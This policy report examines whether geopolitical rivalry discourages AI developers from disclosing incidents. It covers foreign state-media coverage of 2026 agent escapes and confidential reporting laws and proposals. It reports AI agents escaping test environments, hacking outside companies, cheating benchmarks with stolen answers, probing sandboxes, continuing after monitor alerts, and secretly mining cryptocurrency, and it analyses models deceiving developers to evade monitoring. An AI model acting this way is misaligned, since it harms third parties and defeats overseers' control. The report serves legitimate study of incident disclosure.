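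Content analysis of state media suggests that how much they criticise a rival may not depend much on how often the rival fails. Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018), in *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, studied about 100,000 articles from 13 years of the Russian newspaper Izvestia. They counted mentions of the United States and used a computer to classify how the articles framed it, based on word associations carried over from English. Izvestia mentioned the United States more often in the month after a downturn in the Russian economy, and those articles emphasised American moral failings and threats to the United States.

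If Chinese editors work in a similar way, the amount of hostile coverage depends largely on events in China. A company would then gain little by withholding one incident, because editors who wanted an American failure could easily find another. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests in its survey of coverage of the breach that Chinese outlets may give a story a patriotic angle without any order from Beijing, because they know that nationalism sells.

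### What Beijing Review made of the breach

Beijing Review wrote for foreign readers, so its article shows how a state outlet might use an accident to influence opinion abroad. Beijing Review first outlines the breach accurately, quoting OpenAI's description of its models as "hyperfocused". It then argues that traditional cybersecurity, built to stop human hackers, can't keep up with AI.

The magazine also cites the reported American use of AI in a military strike in Venezuela, the exemption for military systems in the European Union's AI Act, and drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. None of these involved a model escaping from a test. They extend the criticism from OpenAI to Western governments, but they also reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, and the magazine ultimately blames "the global AI industry".

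It recommends putting security first, using AI to monitor AI, and cooperating internationally. It says that Chinese technology "ultimately neutralized" the incident, and presents this as evidence that no country can manage alone. It also says that "small yard, high fence" barriers prevent countries from sharing security information and repairing flaws together. American officials use that phrase to describe their tight controls on a few technologies, so it is using the breach to argue against restricting China's access to technology.

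Beijing Review treated OpenAI mildly, and far more mildly than members of the US Congress did. It did not call for a ban on OpenAI's products or mention how long the company took to notice the attack.

### The Chinese model that helped Hugging Face

The claim that Chinese technology neutralised the attack greatly exaggerates a real event. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the company's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker.

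Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Beijing company Z.ai. Running it on its own machines let Hugging Face finish in hours what would usually have taken days, and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

This was mostly investigation after the attack. ChinaTalk cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who read both OpenAI's report and the independent report by METR and Redwood Research and saw no evidence that open-source models had helped significantly to defend against it in real time.

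Western outlets began exaggerating the story before Chinese ones did. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) said that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack as well as to understand its scope. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that the company had used the model to detect and respond to the breach. Even Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that the model had helped contain the attack very quickly. China Daily then reported that GLM-5.2 had helped bring the incident under control. Global Times said that Hugging Face had successfully dealt with the attack with the model's help, and Beijing Review said that the incident had been neutralised.

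China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, used the story to frighten people at home. According to a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, it warned readers that an escaped AI might target their phones and computers next. It also wrongly said that "the testers", who worked for OpenAI, had been forced to switch to a Chinese model, when the victim had made the switch.

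OpenAI could not have prevented most of this by staying silent. Five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, Hugging Face had published the awkward fact that American models had refused to help a victim while a Chinese model had not. OpenAI's admission added that the attacker was also American.

### What the coverage cost

Losing customers is the easiest harm to imagine. A Reuters report of 23 July, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), described fears that American guardrails would drive customers doing security work towards Chinese models. Global Times published its article three days later. The fears were also more about the refusals than the accident, and OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders.

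Z.ai was already doing very well before the publicity. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the company's market value rose from $7 billion at its January share offering to $65 billion by 17 July, a day after Hugging Face mentioned the model. Six days later, Reuters put the rise in the share price at nearly nine-fold, so the publicity does not seem to have raised the company's value much further.

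State media could still lose American companies business in countries where Chinese companies also sell. Sanlihe came close to advertising when it told banks, hospitals, government platforms and manufacturers not to hand their data to a cloud model that nobody could control. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, similarly argued for running models locally, though he denied that the episode simply proved Chinese models better. No sales figures show that customers in other countries followed this advice.

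No government appears to have banned an American model because of the coverage either. The clearest political consequence was in Washington, where two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the breach as an example, but they had already written a draft dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an analysis from DeepLearning.AI.

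The story was more useful in diplomacy. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, published in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, Wei (2026) used it to criticise American proposals to restrict or sanction Chinese open-source models. The point made by Wei, a former CCTV correspondent, was effective because Washington was describing these models as a threat while an American company was relying on one.

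This kind of embarrassment falls mainly on the US government. It would give a company reason to hide an incident only if the government showed its displeasure or the company's executives cared about the diplomatic argument themselves. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been very worried. According to ChinaTalk, it published a Chinese translation along with its technical report on 26 August, as METR and Redwood did with theirs. Chinese journalists could have translated the report themselves, but a company that feared Chinese coverage would be unlikely to have made it easier.

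### Disclosure as a sales trick

Chinese officials and media sometimes question the motive behind a disclosure instead of treating it as an admission of failure. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" because it sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A developer can't avoid an accusation about motive by having fewer accidents or removing technical details from its disclosures.

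Xinhua's August analysis includes a section on "commercial hype" that draws almost entirely on Western sources. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London pointed out that OpenAI's description of its unreleased model's hacking skills also served as an advertisement. Xinhua also quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had compared Anthropic's announcement of Mythos to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Altman was attacking a competitor, but three months later Chinese state media used his words against the whole American industry, including OpenAI.

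Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV channel that ChinaTalk regards as an authoritative voice for Beijing, went further in a commentary on 30 August. It accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue and asked for a scientific definition of safety that both countries could accept. The commentary appeared a few weeks before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, which suggests that its writers were preparing a negotiating position.

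This treatment has mixed effects for a developer deciding whether to disclose. A newspaper that calls a warning hype can't easily use the same warning as proof that the company is dangerously careless, although Xinhua tried both arguments in one article. But the warning does less good if foreign readers don't believe it. In Ding's model, a rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated is more likely to speed up its own research.

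### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

On 6 August 2026, the American cybersecurity company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, had got out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software). Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model probed its surroundings, found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers, without attacking anyone.

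Frontier had built the sandbox with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The network settings allowed some outside connections, including to GitHub, though Frontier said it had not intended to give the model internet access. The institute called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users had to configure the software themselves. It also told Bloomberg that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims, according to a report reprinted by Insurance Journal.

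Kimi K3 cheated, but it escaped partly because of a configuration error. Anthropic's Claude models also got out partly because of such an error, and they went on to do much worse, breaking into real organisations. The press on each side covered the rival's failures in rather similar ways. Reuters reported that Kimi K3 had escaped an environment developed by the British institute but left out the institute's objection, which made a configuration error sound like the defeat of a government's defences.

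Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made Kimi "a very good hacking model". Chinese outlets had just praised GLM-5.2 for much the same permissiveness, because it had let Hugging Face's defenders do their work.

Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters or Bloomberg. It had not hidden an incident, since the test ran on another company's machines and Moonshot may have learned of it from reporters. The Chinese state media outlets Xinhua and Sanlihe published their articles about American models escaping three days after Frontier's announcement, and neither mentioned Kimi K3. Nor did CCTV's October survey, whose only examples of AI causing trouble inside China were face-swapping fraud and computer-generated rumours.

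A Chinese developer therefore has less to fear from journalists at home than OpenAI does, and less reason to expect that someone else will reveal an incident first. That expectation seems to have prompted many of the American disclosures.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Two Western government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 without waiting for the company to report what the model could do. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

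In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions.

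People could use this assessment to argue for or against restrictions. Supporters can point out that a freely downloadable model can attack a small, weakly defended network. Opponents can reply that the model is far behind the American models and that four closed models had already completed the same exercise.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek was more damaging and more openly political. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

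Calls to restrict Chinese models did not depend on these tests. Australia, Texas and several other governments had banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, mostly because of concerns about data security. In June 2025 members of Congress proposed barring federal agencies from using AI made in rival countries. Nine days before Frontier announced its result, Wei was already writing about proposals to restrict Chinese models worldwide. According to China Daily, an executive at OpenAI, an American competitor, had also warned that widespread use of capable Chinese open models could create security risks.

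Bans on Chinese models are therefore a more realistic threat than Chinese bans on American ones, but a Chinese developer can do little to avoid a ban by keeping quiet about incidents, because anyone can test a model whose weights are public. The developer can conceal only what happened inside the company, such as an agent misbehaving during training.

### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies publish little about dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis found safety results for very few of their models, and no leading Chinese company appears to have anything like OpenAI's public list of misalignment cases.

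There are some exceptions. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in Nature on its R1 model included safety tests, which rated the model as moderately safe and roughly comparable to an older OpenAI model. According to Thorbecke, a more recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Neither paper is an incident report, but a company that greatly feared bad foreign press would probably have left out that warning.

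Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has been more systematic. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory then published tests of Chinese and American models on abilities such as hacking, deception and helping to make biological weapons. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in the red. Because the laboratory tested the models itself, the results reveal little about what the companies found in their own tests.

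At least one group has disclosed an actual incident. At the end of 2025, *Let It Flow*, a technical paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, described an agent that had secretly used their computers to mine cryptocurrency during training. When a firewall raised the alarm, the researchers first suspected an ordinary security breach. The account took up a small part of a long paper, and English-language media noticed it only in March 2026.

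Krueger (2026) was probably referring to that case in *Rogue AI is already here*, an opinion article for Fortune. The article listed a Chinese agent's cryptocurrency mining beside two misbehaving agents in the West and complained that there had been no explanation and no legal duty to disclose it. If it was the same case, the researchers had volunteered the information and the article presented it as evidence of secrecy. This sort of response could teach developers to leave such information out, although Krueger was arguing that AI everywhere was getting out of control and did not single out China.

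The Chinese government is more open about AI risk in general. In September 2026 it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with an English translation. The framework says that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about the possibility of AI escaping human control. Like the warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus, though, it does not describe a particular accident.

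### Why Chinese companies publish less

Chinese developers may have less to report because their models are weaker. Eric Xu of Huawei wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers speed up until they could feel the risks too. The results for Kimi K3 partly support this explanation, since the model usually gets stuck halfway through a simulated break-in and is therefore less likely to carry out a real one.

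The weakness of the models can't explain the missing test results, though. OpenAI published an account of GPT-4's dangerous abilities in 2023, and GPT-4 was much less capable than Kimi K3. A company with a weak model can publish a reassuring result, and under the simplest theory of disclosure it should be eager to. Weak models can also misbehave, as the cryptocurrency mining incident showed.

The companies may instead be telling the state but not the public. Chinese law encourages this. Rules in force since November 2025 require most organisations to report a serious cybersecurity incident to their provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report within one. Developers must also file their public chatbots with the government and submit a safety assessment, most of which concerns forbidden content. CCTV reported that 1,112 generative AI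 services had done so by the end of August 2026. None of these rules requires the company to tell the public.

Companies have good reason to be careful about whom they tell first. In 2021 staff at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended the business from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Regulations in force since that September also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

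Those regulations are the clearest example of a government restricting security information partly to keep it from foreigners. They cover software flaws rather than the behaviour of AI models, but a Chinese developer whose agent escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw might still have to omit the most important details from any public account.

The Chinese state may not learn much about misbehaving agents. Its cybersecurity rules would probably cover an agent that broke into another organisation's systems, but not an alarming test result. Cheng Ying, a researcher at a government institute, told CCTV that filing and sandboxes no longer suit autonomous agents, and that people often discover a problem only when they trace it afterwards. Cheng wants agents to carry identities and keep logs. A government researcher would have less reason to ask for these measures if regulators already had a full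 record of such incidents.

Fear that a rival country will use a disclosure against them is a more plausible motive for silence among Chinese developers than American ones, because the Chinese developers have more to lose. Z.ai alone reported more than 4 million registered users in March 2026 and customers in 218 countries and regions, and Western governments have already restricted Chinese models. The companies probably don't mind revealing how advanced they are, since they release model weights and publicize their scores. But admitting that an agent had escaped during training would give advocates of a ban something to quote that foreign testers could not have found for themselves.

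However, no Chinese company has publicly given this as a reason. A simpler explanation for their silence is that they must report incidents to the state but not to the public. Chinese companies also compete intensely with one another, and admitting an incident would help domestic competitors too. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in the Chinese market.

Comparing Chinese companies could help separate these explanations, because they answer to the same Chinese regulators. If developers fear foreign bans, those with large sales abroad should disclose fewer internal incidents than those that sell only in China. However, foreign customers may also demand more safety information before they buy, which could obscure this difference.

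## Laws and proposals that keep incident reports confidential

American states and the European Union have created channels that let AI developers report accidents to a government without telling the public, and several groups have proposed others. If fear of foreign rivals keeps developers quiet, a channel that hides reports from those rivals should receive reports of incidents the public never heard about.

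### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

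The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the same Cal OES portal.

California exempts AI safety incident reports from its public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual totals (McGuireWoods, 2025). Companies that break the law requiring these reports, or make misleading statements, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

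Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need may read the summaries. This requirement is the part of the law most likely to reveal an alarming test result to the office before anything goes wrong, although it covers only the assessments that a company decides to make.

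SB 53 also contains a rule that could help test the claim about geopolitical rivalry. Developers may redact the safety documents that the law makes them publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. They must describe the justification for each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, let a company withhold information without specifying which type of rival it feared. Counting the California redactions by justification would at least show how often companies cite national security, though many companies could truthfully cite trade secrets as well.

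New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of their internal models, and that a finding about national security is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

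Federal law could still override state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. On 23 July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight and reporting for frontier AI. California's law allows the emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard.

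The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta did not, signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

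Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to national regulators. The deadline is 15 days, ten if someone may have died, or two for a widespread infringement, according to Latham & Watkins. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Frontier developers' accidents fall mainly under the rules for general-purpose models.

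### Why the Hugging Face breach may not have counted

Arnold and Llerena compared the facts known in July 2026 about the Hugging Face breach with the three states' shared definition. The breach clearly falls outside three of the definition's four categories.

Theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they hurt nobody and did limited financial damage.

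The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it applies only when three conditions hold together.

This criterion requires that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating OpenAI. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence that an OpenAI monitoring tool had raised an alert in June, and that staff let the test continue, slightly weakens the case for deception.

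The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. The agents were being tested on a benchmark, ExploitGym, but it was meant to elicit hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far removed from the mass injury or damage that the laws are meant to address, and note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. One could reasonably argue that the incident qualifies, because it involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evaded its developer's control, both of which are included in California's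 definition of catastrophic risk. However, the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have concluded in good faith that the company did not have to report the breach. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether a model deceived anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees the same difficulty in a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

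A duty to report would have changed little in this case. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. The European code would probably have required a report by 25 July, because an attack on another company's systems resembles a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Medicare incident is a better test of the deadline. If OpenAI discovered it on 15 August, a 15-day limit would have expired on 30 August, but OpenAI did not email Australia until 10 September. Nobody was hurt in that incident either, so it probably fell outside the definition. Even if it had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it to the California government, not to the victim.

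Arnold and Llerena want light reports on a much wider range of events, including anything unexpected that shows advanced ability in hacking or biology. They also want reports to include more detail, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long detection took and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. Requiring developers to report earlier incidents could have mattered a great deal after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse a regulator with investigative powers than the members of Congress who asked it about similar cases.

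### The proposed alternatives

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and on 4 August the group published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had just hacked, helped write it with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that organisations now tend to investigate AI incidents internally, so the lessons stay inside each company. SAFE would collect incident reports confidentially, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

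Members would have to report an AI system that gets into someone else's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. According to the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Members would have to report an incident even if the model mistook its environment for a simulation, so Anthropic's four intrusions would have qualified.

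SAFE's list is much broader than California's definition, and the Hugging Face breach would easily have qualified under SAFE's list. The alliance has more than 120 members but, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Without those two, it would miss most of the known incidents of 2026.

Two years earlier, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, had proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would probably run the hub, because it works closely with companies and does not regulate them. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. It would accept reports of dangerous capabilities as well as accidents, so it would cover evaluation results that had harmed nobody. Companies that shared redacted versions of their reports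 could see more of everyone else's.

To develop a framework for designing incident reporting systems, Wei and Heim compared nine industries. They found that few systems both help companies learn from accidents and hold them accountable, because the two goals tend to require opposite rules. They suggest that a government may need two separate systems. California combines the goals, since the state receives the reports and can also fine the developer. The fines are for failing to report or misleading the state, not for the incident itself.

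The table compares these proposals with California's law.

| | Recipient | Anonymity | Legal protection | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | State knows the company; annual figures are anonymous | Exempt from public records requests | Mostly incidents causing death, injury or huge losses | Yearly totals from 2027 |
| SAFE | Industry exchange, with governments as observers | Confidential | None | Unauthorised access, exposed data, continued probing, some near misses | Preliminary report within 30 days, when appropriate |
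| Federal hub (Croxton and colleagues) | NIST, most likely | Optional; only the hub's staff would know the name | For whistleblowers, against retaliation by employers | Harms, hazards and dangerous capabilities | Partial, with less detail than the government sees |
| Wei and Heim's framework | Depends on the goal; possibly separate bodies for learning and accountability | Open, confidential or anonymous | Fines would deter reports meant for learning | Safety and rights incidents, including near misses | Depends on the goal |

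Gailmard, Spence and Ho (2025) proposed adverse-event reporting for AI, similar to the system for drugs. Wei and Heim group it with measures that apply after a model's release. Such a system could reveal harms that developers never see, because affected users could report them. It would be less suited to accidents like those of 2026, most of which happened during the developers' own training and tests.

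The Frontier Model Forum describes a less formal route, in which a developer briefs an agency about a new ability or threat on terms both sides agree to. This could suit a company afraid of foreign rivals, since very few people would hear the briefing, but the company would also choose what to leave out.

### One near miss under two systems

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in the test software, reaches the internet and tries stolen passwords on a Canadian shipping company's server. None of the passwords work. The developer notices the attempt on a Monday.

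Under SAFE, and assuming that this near miss is one of those members must report, events would unfold roughly as follows:

1. On Monday the developer tells the shipping company and saves its records of the test, including the agent's prompts, actions and credentials. A foreign rival learns nothing unless it has spies at either company or the shipping company tells someone. Even a brief leak would reveal that an agent got out and who was running it.

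2. By Friday, four business days later, the developer sends SAFE a confidential report. A rival could now read about the incident by hacking SAFE, or by belonging to it if members can see one another's reports. The alliance invites "industry, researchers, and government partners" to join, according to Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, so the rules on who may read a report matter as much as the promise of confidentiality.

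3. Within 30 days the developer publishes a preliminary account, if that is appropriate. State media can now use it. If the account mentions that the agent found an unknown flaw without help, rivals also have a good progress signal. Leaving out the developer's name would help only a little, because few companies have such a model.

4. Within 90 days the developer reports on its repairs, and SAFE may publish tests and detection rules based on the incident. These would help a rival's defenders and perhaps give its attackers a few ideas, although by then the flaw should have been repaired.

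SAFE would therefore only delay what a rival learns. A month's delay protects the shipping company and gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw. But a developer worried about rivals catching up would still have to decide how much to publish a few weeks later.

Under California's law, the developer would probably not have to report this near miss, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the developer. The incident might appear in the next quarterly summary of internal risks if the company had assessed it, but only a few state officials would read that summary. When the developer released the model, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, with any redactions it could justify. A foreign rival might infer from those redactions that the company was hiding something for national security reasons.

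If the agent had also hidden what it did and the incident met the definition, the state would receive a short report within 15 days, and the public would eventually see the incident counted in an annual total. A rival might still learn something from a total of one or two incidents, because the law covers so few companies. Otherwise, California's secrecy is nearly complete, but the developer would be protected from its rivals largely because the state would be uninformed too.

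Near misses are probably the most useful incidents to share, but they are also the easiest to conceal, since the target may never notice. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the incident "never gets published", although other organisations running similar systems need to know about it.

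### What confidentiality does not fix

Unless it leaks, a confidential report keeps an incident out of hostile newspapers and hides what it reveals about the developer's progress. It gives developers much less protection from lawsuits. TinyFish quotes the SAFE draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". SAFE's members would have to preserve detailed evidence of their accidents, and a plaintiff's lawyer could demand that evidence in court. SAFE offers companies no equivalent to the limited waiver of penalties that NASA's aviation system offers pilots in return for a report.

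Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attacks, but a company that was attacked has less to fear from a lawsuit than the company whose agent carried out the attack. Soriano also spoke a week after the draft appeared, before anyone had sent SAFE an embarrassing report.

Full immunity would be hard to defend. A reader of CircleID's article on SAFE doubted that lawmakers would offer it to AI companies after AI agents had escaped over the summer, and asked what SAFE could offer the companies instead. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, replied that SAFE would at least give the industry a common record.

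Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps a company's report to the government out of civil lawsuits, but victims can still sue over the attack and use other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, reporting an accident would not itself worsen a company's legal position. The company could still be sued over the accident, so some companies would still prefer not to investigate too closely.

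The custodian of the reports could also become a target for spies. A foreign intelligence service could find, in one place, many companies' reports of how American AI agents escape and which defences fail against them. Even the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been hacked. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where it kept chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data.

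One way to limit the harm from theft is to store less information. California's short reports would give a thief very little, and Croxton and colleagues want forms that allow a lot of information but require only a minimum. But storing less also makes the reports less useful, and Arnold and Llerena complain that existing laws already require too little. SAFE would apparently leave at least some of the evidence with the companies, which spies are presumably already trying to penetrate, so the added risk would be limited to the information the exchange collects and the conclusions it draws.

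Reports could also leak from the officials who are allowed to receive them. California's reports can go to legislators and federal agencies, and the federal hub's staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Arnold and Llerena also want the United States to share selected reports with close allies, and the EU's AI Act already allows Europe to do so under confidentiality agreements. Sharing reports more widely makes them more useful but harder to keep secret. A company that fears China might accept this, but one that fears prosecution would be reluctant to file a report that could reach prosecutors.

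The loss of public scrutiny is a more serious objection. Outsiders found the German wiki and about a dozen other sites. Arnold and Llerena attribute much of the early understanding of the Hugging Face breach to public discussion, including questions from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. If OpenAI had reported both incidents confidentially and the agencies had kept them secret, other developers might not have searched their own records. A company could also use a confidential report as an excuse not to answer questions, saying it had already informed the proper authority.

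Accascina proposes keeping incident reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe, because Accascina worries that "safe" could come to mean safe for the company's reputation. Anthropic's redactions from the METR study show how much a company may remove when it makes that decision itself.

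In Ding's model, a confidential channel also slightly increases public warnings. If companies behaved this way, confidentiality would not have to reduce openness. But the model assumes that nobody outside the channel learns of the report, and SAFE's 30-day publication rule would partly violate that assumption.

Outsiders could also file reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes FLARE-AI, a tool that aims to send one report of a flaw to every company the flaw affects. The tool is still a demonstration and delivers reports to a few organisations. A channel open to outsiders would make it riskier for developers to stay silent about a problem, since someone else might report it first.

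### China's rule on software flaws

Wei and Heim note that China was one of only two jurisdictions that required reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, but its rule concerned illegal content. China's 2021 regulation on software flaws is a closer comparison. It limits what companies may tell foreigners about flaws, and it requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, largely in confidence and often before they have a fix.

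*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry shares the reports and found that the recipients included part of the Ministry of State Security. The Ministry of State Security runs hacking operations abroad, so it could exploit a reported flaw before the product's maker fixed it.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China had used a growing number of previously unknown flaws over the past year, and said this probably reflected the new rule's first full year. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the hackers may simply have become more skilled, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular mandatory report. Earlier evidence of misuse came in 2017, when the American security company Recorded Future found that China's national database of flaws, which the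 Ministry of State Security runs, was slow to publish some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. Recorded Future later found that publication dates in the database had been changed, apparently to hide the delays.

An AI incident report could be useful to an intelligence agency. If an AI agent escapes by exploiting an unknown flaw, the report describes a working attack. American law doesn't require companies to hand over every flaw they find, but the US government has a formal process for deciding which of the flaws it knows about to keep for its own use. California may send incident reports to the federal government, so a foreign customer of OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether US intelligence agencies would read them.

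The obvious safeguard is to send technical details to the maker of the flawed software first, as OpenAI did in July, and to leave them out of the government's report until a repair is available. A law could also forbid the government to use reports for intelligence or hacking. American companies might trust their own government to obey such a law, but the Chinese government almost certainly wouldn't, and American companies would be equally suspicious of a similar promise from Beijing.

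China's rule also shows that keeping reports secret from foreigners does not by itself make companies report to their own government. In the Log4j case, Alibaba readily told a foreign organisation about the flaw, and China penalised it for informing the government too slowly.

### No evidence yet that confidentiality increases AI reporting

None of these schemes has yet produced public data showing that confidentiality leads AI developers to report more. California has not released its first annual figures, New York's law has not taken effect, and the federal hub is still a proposal. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki but has not published a count of such reports. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation (Campus Technology, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026) and was still asking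 for comments on its draft of SAFE.

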